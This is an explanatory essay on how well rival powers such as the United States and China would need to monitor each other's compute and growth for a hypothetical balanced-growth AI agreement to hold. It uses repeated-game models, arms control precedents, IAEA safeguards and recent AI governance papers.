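# How well major powers must see each other's resources and capabilities for a balanced-growth agreement to hold

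## What is a balanced-growth agreement, and why does it depend on observation?

A balanced-growth agreement is a proposed deal between rival powers, typically the United States and China, for a period of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence. Both sides keep growing in wealth, computing capacity and military strength, but they hold their relative strength close to an agreed ratio. If one power grows faster than the terms allow or seizes resources outside them, it has defected, and the other retaliates. No such agreement exists, and Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

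The proposal comes from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, an essay published on 13 March 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can do. The essay is mostly about deals that parties have to make before an "intelligence explosion", a period of accelerating progress in which AI speeds up AI research. Balanced growth, which the essay calls "iterative growth", takes up only a few paragraphs.

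### Why rivals might want one

A balanced-growth agreement is meant to stop any one power from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the others regardless of later retaliation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* adopts, requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The most obvious way to gain such a lead is military superiority, but the paper explores whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all others economically without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The other parties to an agreement might struggle to recognise this, because it may look like ordinary prosperity.

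Forethought illustrates the appeal of a deal with a toy example. The United States and China each hold 10 units of resources today, and both believe that, without a deal, one of them will win a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall back to 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. In symbols, the utility of r units is log₁₀(r). A power with probability p of winning then has an expected utility of

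p × log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − p) × log₁₀(1) = 4p

and would swap the gamble for a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds that comes to 10², or 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000, fifty times as much.

Nearly all of this depends on valuing resources logarithmically. A power that valued every unit equally would value the same gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to share. An even split beats racing for both sides as long as neither puts its chance of winning above about 92%, but the joint gain from a deal (the 10,000 units minus the guaranteed amounts that would just satisfy each side) drops from 9,800 units at even odds to 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance, and to 879 at 99%. Forethought also proves that the expected gain shrinks with time, because today's odds are the best guess of tomorrow's, and news that pushes the odds away from even reduces the gain by more than equally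 large news in the other direction increases it. Both powers should therefore sign early, though Forethought concedes that an early deal has to rely on monitoring and enforcement that nobody has properly tested.

The winner-takes-nearly-all premise can also be disputed. RAND describes a view, based on the economics of technological change, in which rivals invest, imitate and reallocate resources until early advantages erode. If so, the loser would get much more than 1 unit without a deal, and an elaborate deal would have less to offer.

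The example also assumes that both sides keep their word. Forethought does not extend it to cheating, but doing so is simple. On the logarithmic scale, a guaranteed 5,000 units is worth about 3.7, the even gamble is worth 2, and ending up with 1 unit is worth 0. Suppose a power that signs and complies runs some risk of ending up with 1 unit because its rival broke away unnoticed. If that power thinks it has an even chance of winning the race, signing still beats racing until the risk reaches about 46%. If it thinks its chance is 80%, the limit is about 13%, and at 90% it is under 3%. These are toy numbers, but they illustrate that a power that believes it is ahead needs far better assurance of its rival's compliance than one that fears it is behind.

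### How one large bargain becomes many small ones

No authority can enforce a contract between the United States and China. States often keep agreements anyway, because breaking them brings sanctions and a bad reputation. As Forethought points out, those consequences stop mattering to a state that can win a decisive strategic advantage by reneging. A single promise to share the future would therefore fail if its only test came when a state could gain that advantage.

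Forethought's answer is to break the promise up. The two powers grow in proportion, year after year, on the mutual understanding that either will punish the other for growing too fast. A small excess meets a small punishment, and at no point does the whole prize ride on one decision. The essay names three conditions for this to work:

1. Each party's resources and strategic capabilities are "sufficiently observable".
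2. Growth is balanced in such a way that no single act of defection can be decisive.
3. Both parties are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

The idea that patience matters comes from the theory of repeated games, in which cooperation can last if the players value future rounds enough relative to the one-time gain from cheating. Whether a single defection could be decisive depends on technology, particularly on whether the available weapons and systems favour attack or defence. Forethought's precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable and neither had much to gain from striking first. By analogy, two AI powers might deliberately leave each other a way to disable their systems, so that either would need a much larger lead before it could gain from full defection. For observability, the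 essay cites the SALT and START nuclear treaties, which relied on satellites and on-site inspections.

The listed conditions are connected, because the size of "a single act of defection" depends on how long it grows before the other side notices. If inspectors find a hidden data centre in its first month, the breach is small and the injured party can answer it with a small penalty. After three years of compounding growth, there may be no useful response left. Poor observation therefore delays punishment and also lets an ordinary violation become a decisive one.

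Forethought itself worries that the technologies that would let one power break away "could be relatively easy to amass in secret", and so hard to monitor. It considers having each power program AI systems to punish violations, including its own, but notes that rivals would still have to check that these systems do what their owner claims. Overall, Forethought is "fairly unsure" that a deal of this size is possible, though more hopeful than not.

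*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is a critical reply to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down together. In the discussion below the reply, the critic contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect one. The critic says a dangerous advance in AI has no such signal, and compares it to a world in which the only evidence of a nuclear launch was a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that one might have happened. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) likewise allows that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". Both points apply most strongly to an agreement that waits for one dramatic event. A balanced-growth agreement needs a running account of how fast each side is growing, which is more tedious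 but perhaps more achievable. But the objection still applies if a software breakthrough can change the balance without showing up in that account.

### How it differs from a pause, a cap and disarmament

Most proposals for international agreements on AI would stop or limit something. A pause halts development for everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something close to a pause. The agreement would hold off AI far beyond human ability, and the paper acknowledges that the world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and the United States would give up its technological lead. A cap sets a fixed limit and allows everything below it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines a cap that bars large training runs (the computations that create new AI models) but lets existing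 AI systems continue permitted work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a common way to set such a limit, the "compute threshold", which is the quantity of computing capacity above which a violation becomes possible. Disarmament goes further than a pause or a cap because the parties give up things they already have.

A balanced-growth agreement limits the ratio between two powers' strength, so both could become a thousand times stronger and still comply. This makes the agreement easier to sell to governments that want the wealth, but harder to check. An inspector enforcing a ban on large training runs can judge one country at a time, because the ban applies whatever the rival is doing. Under a ratio, whether a new Chinese data centre breaks the agreement depends on what the Americans built that year, so somebody has to measure both sides on the same scale and at about the same time.

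The most detailed scheme of this general kind is Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. It mixes the types. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time, until they pause in the mid-2030s at systems around the level of the best human minds. Nations also limit economic growth to one doubling a year through "compute cap-and-trade", a market in permits for computing capacity, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. The plan limits growth because differences in growth rates compound. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. From an equal start, the American economy is about nine times larger after ten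 years, and could crush its rival.

### Watching a ratio that moves

Suppose two powers start with 60 and 40 units and agree to keep that proportion while both double every year. After five years they hold 1,920 and 1,280. The gap between them has grown from 20 units to 640, but neither has broken the agreement. Now suppose the smaller power secretly grows by 120% a year instead of 100%.

| Year | Larger power | Smaller power, complying | Its share | Smaller power, cheating | Its share |
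|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 40 | 40% |
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 40% | 88 | 42.3% |
| 2 | 240 | 160 | 40% | 194 | 44.6% |
| 3 | 480 | 320 | 40% | 426 | 47.0% |
| 4 | 960 | 640 | 40% | 937 | 49.4% |
| 5 | 1,920 | 1,280 | 40% | 2,061 | 51.8% |

The cheating is hard to spot at first. After one year the smaller power has 88 units when it should have 80, a difference too small to detect with a 10% margin of error. After a little over four years it catches up with the larger power, and soon afterwards it overtakes it.

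Old information also misleads, even when everyone is honest. If the larger power compares its own holdings today with an accurate count of its rival's holdings from six months ago, it will think the split is 68:32. It might then grant its rival growth it was not owed. Under a fixed cap, the same count would be out of date, but there would be no ratio for it to distort.

Someone also has to choose the ratio, and 60:40 is as much a political settlement as a measurement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that fear of a common danger does not settle disputes over relative power. Washington would find it hard to accept terms that let China catch up, and Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Good monitoring can reveal that a power has broken the terms, but it doesn't give that power a reason to keep supporting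 them.

It is also not obvious what the 60 and the 40 should measure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists the United States as ahead in AI models, by perhaps eight months, and in commercial jets and tonnage sent to orbit. It lists China as ahead in batteries, power plants, industrial robots, most metals and many other areas.

AI chips get most of the attention because access to them is, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the most important ingredient in developing AI. They are also unusually easy to trace because, according to Astral Codex Ten, only a few companies can design them, only a few factories can make them, and most sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

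"Compute" means the processing capacity that these chips supply for training and running AI systems. Because some chips are much faster than others, analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, so a chip with twice that capacity counts as two.

Arms control specialists also distinguish monitoring, which is collecting evidence, from verification, which is judging from that evidence whether a party is complying. Some of the evidence comes from inspectors admitted by the other side. The rest comes from what treaties call national technical means, the satellites, sensors and other intelligence that a state can use without its rival's consent. For example, a state might monitor its rival by photographing a new data centre from a satellite, but to verify that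 the building takes its owner from 40% to 42%, it must also know what is inside the building and what the other power has built in the meantime.

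## When does imperfect observation still support cooperation?

A balanced-growth agreement could hold even though neither power would know exactly what the other has. Monitoring only has to be good enough that each power expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. The theory of repeated games offers a way to work out how good that is.

### How late can discovery come?

Suppose each power chooses in every period, say every quarter, whether to comply or cheat. While both comply, each gets a payoff of c per period. A power that cheats unnoticed gets d, which is more than c. Once the other side notices, the deal ends for good and both race, which gives each only p. Game theorists call this threat of permanent collapse a "grim trigger". Each power weights the next period's payoff by δ (delta), so with a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next quarter is worth 9 today.

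A power that complies for ever can expect a total of c/(1 − δ). If a power starts cheating today and its rival notices after L periods, it gets d until then and p afterwards, for a total of

d × (1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) + p × δᴸ/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

δᴸ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

L is the detection lag. With c = 3, d = 4 and p = 1, the right-hand side is one third. A power with a δ of 0.9 then has no reason to cheat if its rival would notice within 10 periods, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35, just above one third. At 11 periods the figure drops to 0.31, and the power does better by cheating. A less patient power, with a δ of 0.7, would cheat unless its rival noticed within 3 periods. If a period is a quarter, these limits are two and a half years and nine months. A larger gain from cheating also shortens the limit. If undetected cheating yielded 6 instead of 4, the patient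 power's rival would have to notice within 4 periods.

More ambitious agreements tend to create a stronger temptation to cheat. Scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this is because most treaties ask for little. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two states have tariffs of 100% and a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5% tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%. A balanced-growth agreement would be very deep for a power that expected to win the race, so the good record of shallower treaties is weak evidence that this one would hold.

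Some of the scholars they criticised thought that a high chance of discovery would deter cheating even if no sanctions followed. The calculation above gives little support to that view. If p equals c, so that a cheat who is discovered faces nothing worse than a return to normal, the tolerable lag falls to zero.

### How often must inspectors catch a cheat?

Intelligence doesn't arrive on a fixed schedule, so it is more realistic to give the rival some chance q of noticing in each period. A cheat then gets d now, and in the next period it faces either permanent punishment or another go. Writing V for the total value of cheating,

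V = d + δ × [q × p/(1 − δ) + (1 − q) × V]

Solving for V and comparing it with c/(1 − δ) gives the condition for cooperation:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c)/(δ(c − p))

With the same payoffs, q has to be only about 5.6% at a δ of 0.9, and 21% at a δ of 0.7. At 5.6%, a power that cheats could expect to go undetected in about 19 periods out of 20, but it would still do better by complying, because it risks detection again every period and the punishment never ends.

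The 5.6% figure offers little reassurance because the calculation behind it treats the gains from cheating as small and steady, and depends on the injured power being able to punish as effectively in the twelfth period as in the first. If 12 uninterrupted periods of cheating were enough for a decisive strategic advantage, the chance of escaping notice for that long would be 0.944¹², or about half, which no government would accept.

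The incentive to cheat changes too. Suppose a power that completes the 12-period dash receives w in every later period, and that its rival can still stop it if it notices in time. At a q of 5.6%, the dash pays if w is even slightly more than c. That level of detection leaves a power exactly indifferent between complying and ordinary cheating, so any extra prize tips the balance. Larger prizes require much better detection:

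| Value of winning, per period | Detection needed, per period | Chance that a 12-period dash escapes notice |
|---|---|---|
| No decisive advantage | 5.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 24% |
| 100 | 24% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 0.5% |

These figures assume a δ of 0.9 and the earlier payoffs. They measure how much a government values an outcome, and that value may rise far more slowly than the resources the government controls. They are also optimistic, because a rival that notices a violation in period 11 may have no time to respond.

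Patience, one of Forethought's three conditions for balanced growth, stops helping when a dash can win a large enough prize. In the ordinary game, raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the detection rate needed for cooperation from 5.6% to 0.5%, because a more patient power cares more about losing future cooperation. When a dash can win a prize worth 100 per period, the same change raises the needed rate from 24% to 27%, because a more patient power also cares more about dominating its rival forever.

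### What do false alarms cost?

Monitoring can also accuse a power that has kept its word. Let f be the chance of a false alarm in each period, and suppose that every alarm ends the deal. Complying no longer protects a power from punishment, so it becomes less attractive, and detection has to improve to make up for it:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c)/(δ(c − p)) + f × (d − p)/(c − p)

With the original payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the requirement is 5.6% plus 1.5 times f. A false-alarm rate of 2.5% raises it to about 9.3%. At that rate, a deal between two perfectly honest powers would last 40 periods on average.

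O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argued that a verification system that gives more ambiguous evidence may deter violations better and also avoid more false alarms. American officials had wanted systems that returned unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. The formula illustrates the point about deterrence. Suppose a system reports only certain proof, so it produces no false accusations, and catches a cheat 5% of the time. That is just short of the 5.6% it needs. A second system also reports weaker signs, which leads to false accusations against an honest power 3% of the time. It needs to catch a cheat about 10% of the time, and it does so 20% of the time, well above the requirement.

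Rivals could respond to a sign of cheating by punishing for a while and then cooperating again, which is less crude than ending the deal every time. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explained how this works in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high. The firms can see the market price but not each other's output, and the price falls both when a firm secretly overproduces and when demand is weak. So they agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, every firm returns to ordinary competition for a fixed time, and then the cartel resumes.

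In Green and Porter's numerical illustration, the price drops below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel therefore has roughly one price war a year and spends about a fifth of its time in one. Every firm can work out that nobody has cheated and that weak demand caused the low price, but they all have to carry out the punishment anyway, because otherwise each firm would learn that overproducing was safe. Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s were close to these numbers.

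Under noisy monitoring, occasionally punishing a country that has complied may be part of what makes a balanced-growth agreement work, so a bout of retaliation wouldn't prove that the agreement had failed. But the cartel has advantages that two AI powers would lack. Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, but a balanced-growth agreement would cover a period of rapid change. They also assume that all firms see the same price, whereas Washington's estimate of Chinese computing capacity might rest on secret intelligence, leaving Beijing unable to tell an honest mistake from a pretext.

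A price war also leaves the cartel roughly where it began, whereas retaliating with faster growth would not leave the two powers where they started. Ten periods of unrestrained growth would cover most of the 12-period dash in the example above. Temporary sanctions would be safer, provided they were severe enough to deter cheating. Two powers do have an advantage over the cartel, because each knows whom to punish, while Green and Porter's firms cannot single out an offender.

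Real errors are also unlikely to be random. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, considered imperfect intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation, and problems of interpretation and control in arms races of the 19th and 20th centuries. Better satellites would improve intelligence but help much less with the other three problems. For example, a government can count its rival's new data centres accurately and still misjudge what they are for.

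In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke later simulated an arms race in which states bargain tacitly, by changing how much they build instead of negotiating. The strategies they tested included "cautious reciprocity", in which a state answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. They also gave the states a bias in how they saw each other. They remarked that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that assuming a smaller one would have been "historically naive".

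Bias is worse than random error because it accumulates. If each power overestimates the other's latest expansion by 5% and then matches its estimate, after ten rounds each expansion is 63% larger than the first, even though both sides meant only to keep pace. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel out. A balanced-growth agreement would therefore benefit more from a shared set of figures, even fairly rough ones, than from two precise but separate estimates biased by suspicion.

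### When suspicion leads to war

The worst response to cheating considered so far is a return to racing. But a power that believes its rival is about to win might attack instead.

War is costly, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. The standard explanation in political science for why rational governments may still fail to reach one comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If power is shifting, the rising state can promise to treat the declining state well in the future, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

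In a balanced-growth agreement, two powers try to bargain over shifts in their relative power. If the ratio of their power stays constant, neither has to trust the other's promise about what it would do with a commanding lead. But each has to be able to see that the ratio isn't changing.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examined what happens when a state can't reliably see whether its rival is arming. If it could, and the new weapons would shift power by enough to outweigh the harm from a war, it would threaten to attack. The rival would expect this and not arm, so there would be no war. When the state can't see well, the rival may gamble that it can arm in secret. The state knows this and may attack on suspicion, sometimes hitting a country that wasn't arming. Debs and Monteiro applied the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the simplest version,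 a state attacks when the probability that its rival is breaking away, multiplied by the harm from being dominated, exceeds the harm from war. If domination would be five times as bad as war, a suspicion of just over 20% is enough.

The danger can be purely economic. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) described a commitment problem that arises when a powerful state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its dominant position in the world economy, and concluded that a weaker state may prefer war even while it is rising. A power that held 40% under a 60:40 agreement might therefore watch for signs of economic exclusion as closely as for a military build-up, and its rival would have to reassure it about both.

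*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the same kind of argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. If ASI would undermine nuclear deterrence, a rival has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before anyone finishes building it. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

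The calculations above assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by cheating whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about cooperation. They argue that the dangers of ASI, including the danger that its makers lose control of it, create a "trust dilemma", in which both states would rather hold back and would race only if they expected the other to. In the earlier notation, d is then lower than c, so neither state gains by cheating while the other cooperates. Observation only has to reassure each state that the other is holding back.

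That may be right about a ban on ASI, but it is harder to apply to balanced growth, where both sides keep building because they want the benefits. Katzke and Futerman also rely on an ASI project being easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which they say verification has worked in the past. Under a balanced-growth agreement, the parties would have to monitor the economy itself.

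Better information also doesn't always reduce risk-taking. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for speed as they race to deploy a dangerous military technology. In the model, states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but take more risks if they learn that they are close. A balanced-growth agreement with a nearly even ratio would deliberately keep the powers close. If it collapsed, good monitoring would have given each power precise and alarming evidence of how close its rival was.

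### Could a bargain survive without monitoring?

Stafford and Trager (2022) reach a more hopeful result in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states that have renounced nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader in AI could strike a similar bargain with a laggard, and whether the bargain could last if one of them couldn't see what the other was doing.

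In their model, two states each decide in every period whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Each discovery has a fixed chance of leading to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Under the bargain, the laggard stops researching, and the leader hands over one older discovery for every new one it makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the terms, both do what they would have done without a deal, which may mean racing until one of them wins.

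The leader gains because it is certain to win. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. But sometimes the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the gap must be exactly two discoveries. If it is one, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share.

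In two versions of the model, one side can't fully observe the other. In the first, the laggard can research in secret, but an accident or much use of its discoveries would expose it. For some values of the model's parameters, the laggard cheats, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share. For others, secret research isn't worthwhile, particularly when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or very damaging. In the second version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader has to hand one over on a fixed schedule. Cooperation can hold here too, but a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing to hand over, and the laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating.

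A balanced-growth agreement has some of the same structure. No outside authority enforces the terms, and the weaker party stays strong enough to threaten a return to racing. Stafford and Trager show why that threat is valuable by considering a deal in which the leader pays the laggard cash instead of sharing technology. As the gap between them widens, the leader has less reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this, and in some cases the deal fails before it starts. A fixed ratio between the two sides would guard against this, at least as long as both could confirm it.

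The assumptions that make poor monitoring tolerable fit a balanced-growth agreement much less well. The laggard in the model has already given up on reaching transformative AI first, so it loses little if the leader is closer than it admits. Under balanced growth, neither side has conceded the race, and each fears that the other has a hidden lead. The model's laggard is also supposed to do no research, so an accident reveals that it has cheated. If both powers legally run large research programmes, an accident doesn't show that either has cheated. Stafford and Trager note that some laggards would stay honest even if secret research could never cause an accident, because they would rather receive technology free than pay to develop their own. A balanced-growth agreement doesn't by itself include such a transfer, though the powers could add one.

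Both versions also work best when any given discovery is unlikely to be the decisive one, but during an intelligence explosion, each advance might bring the decisive one closer. The model also leaves out war and sabotage. Stafford and Trager prevent only one player at a time from seeing the other, so they don't test a bargain in which neither side can see the other.

They write that, in practice, some ability to detect "cheating on a grand scale" will often be helpful or even necessary. They think states would probably have this ability, since a large secret programme has to hire people and acquire resources. Hiring may become a poor clue if AI systems take over most of the research, and the other side would then have to rely on finding the chips, buildings and electricity.

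## How much must be seen, and how early?

American officials asked whether they would discover a serious arms control violation early enough to do something about it, a standard specialists call "adequate" or "effective" verification. Arms control has never depended on finding every hidden missile. Paul Nitze, a former ambassador, described this standard to the Senate during hearings on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. If the Soviets went beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", he said, the United States should be able to detect it in time to respond effectively and deny them the benefit. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes his words from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1992 report on the START treaty.

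Verification can be good enough even if inspectors miss small violations. William Colby, a former CIA director, told senators in 1988 that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). He was right that some weapons could be hidden. In early 1990 Washington learned that three Eastern European countries had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles that Moscow had not declared, and only because East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. But there were only 72 of them, according to Hafemeister, compared with the 1,846 missiles the Soviets destroyed under the INF Treaty.

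In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. This matters especially for balanced growth, because a power can cheat on a ratio by exceeding it slightly every year. Governments can argue endlessly about which violations are significant, but timing is easier to define precisely.

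### Discovery, decision and response

For a balanced-growth agreement, Nitze's test amounts to an inequality:

detection lag + decision time + response time < breakout time

Once the rival notices a violation, its government has to decide what to do, and its response has to take effect. All of this must happen within the breakout time, which is how long the cheating country needs to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports that a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START drew similar distinctions between collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready.

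A power that can respond quickly to a violation can tolerate slower detection. Suppose a secret data centre would give its owner a decisive lead in 18 months. Satellites spot it after 6 months, the rival's government spends 5 months confirming the finding and choosing a response, and sanctions take another 12 months to work. The total is 23 months, which is too late. Spotting the site after 3 months would only cut the total to 20. But if the rival had prepared sanctions that worked in 6 months, the total would be 17 months, even with the original satellites.

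Gradual cheating is harder to time because it has no obvious moment of discovery. Take again two powers with a 60:40 split that agree to double every year, and suppose the smaller one secretly grows by 120%. Its holdings rise above the permitted level by a further 10% each year. If the larger power can only measure them to within 20%, the excess stays inside the margin of error for t years, where

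1.1ᵗ = 1.2, so t = ln(1.2)/ln(1.1) ≈ 1.9

The smaller power catches up when 1.1ᵗ reaches 1.5, after about 4.3 years. If catching up counts as breakout, the larger power has 2.3 years left to decide and respond.

| Measurement error | Time for the cheating to stand out | Time left before parity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 10% | 1.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 20% | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
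| 40% | 3.5 years | 0.7 years |

This example uses parity as a stand-in for a decisive advantage, which would probably require a much larger lead. With a 20% measurement error, detection takes 45% of the time to parity, no matter how fast the cheat grows. Faster growth shortens the remaining time, but governments still need about as long to decide. If the excess grew by 50% a year, it would be detectable after about five months and the two powers would be level after twelve, leaving less than seven months for everything else.

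A constant error does more harm when a treaty limits a level than when it limits growth. If Washington consistently counted only 80% of China's chips, it would get China's total wrong but its growth rate right. For example, in 1987 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of the treaty that capped the size of underground nuclear tests. American officials had underestimated the geological differences between the two countries' test sites, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. The United States dropped the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site in 1988. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing at the time, believes politics also influenced the charge. The same geological error would have mattered much less for judging whether Soviet tests were getting bigger.

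### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on it

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses inspections and accounts, called safeguards, to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) gives specific figures for both the size of a violation and the speed of detection. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. "Timeliness goals" set how soon inspectors should notice that this much is missing.

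| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

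The goals roughly follow the conversion times, so inspectors check plutonium more often than reactor fuel. But they don't guarantee that anyone could respond before a bomb is built, because a state with separated plutonium might finish one within the month that inspectors have to notice the loss. Other states would still have time to act, though, because one bomb would not let its owner dominate the world.

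The goals also apply only to material that inspectors know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) describes how the agency's older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Baker found no known major failures under the strongest version, although undiscovered failures would not appear in the record.

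The powers have no agreed equivalent for AI. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains why one would be hard to write. Nuclear inspectors can estimate a state's breakout time from its uranium and enrichment plants, and schedule their visits accordingly. Nobody can predict as confidently what a given amount of compute will produce, because researchers do not understand well enough how training compute relates to performance, and new capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Inspectors can also measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, whereas computations leave no physical trace on a chip.

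A "significant quantity" of compute would also need frequent revision, because better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, while eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful for a bomb next year as it is now. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would rather build rules into the chips so that the hardware blocks a forbidden computation before it runs. If that worked, it would eliminate the detection lag for those chips, but it would not cover chips without the mechanism.

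### Why the deadline gets shorter

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to work out how much time a power would have to respond to a secret AI programme. His paper considers a pause in which a leader and a follower both stop making their AI more capable. But their stocks of compute keep growing, as they would under balanced growth, which steadily shortens the time to respond.

In the model, AI capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Better AI makes further research faster. So does more research compute, though quadrupling it only doubles the speed. Compute doubles every six months, so compute growth alone doubles research speed every year. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

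The follower starts six months behind. It progresses through its own research and through "diffusion", meaning that it learns from the leader's advances. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up in

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and must make the remaining progress mostly through its own research. A six-month lead can therefore take much longer than six months to close. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and catching up takes 12 months. The lead and the catch-up time come from scenario judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan derives the diffusion share from them instead of measuring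 it.

Suppose the follower secretly resumes research while the leader keeps to the pause. If the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it has more compute and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. To an outside observer, the gap in capability looks the same at each of these starting points. A rule that gave inspectors ten months to find a violation would therefore catch cheating that began on the first day in time, but not cheating that began a year later.

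Gan combines this with a game in which monitoring costs money. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, a race 1, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Monitoring produces an average of m findings a month about a country that cheats. Over a response window of w months, it therefore catches the cheat with probability 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. If the rival catches it in time, both countries race. Cheating does not pay if

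m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)]/w ≈ 0.383/w

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Each gains 1.5 from restraint over racing, so neither will accept an m above 0.056. At that level, monitoring can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time is shorter than this, and the monitoring needed to deter the follower would reduce payoffs by more than the agreement adds.

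| Version of the example | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 12.0 months | 10.9 |
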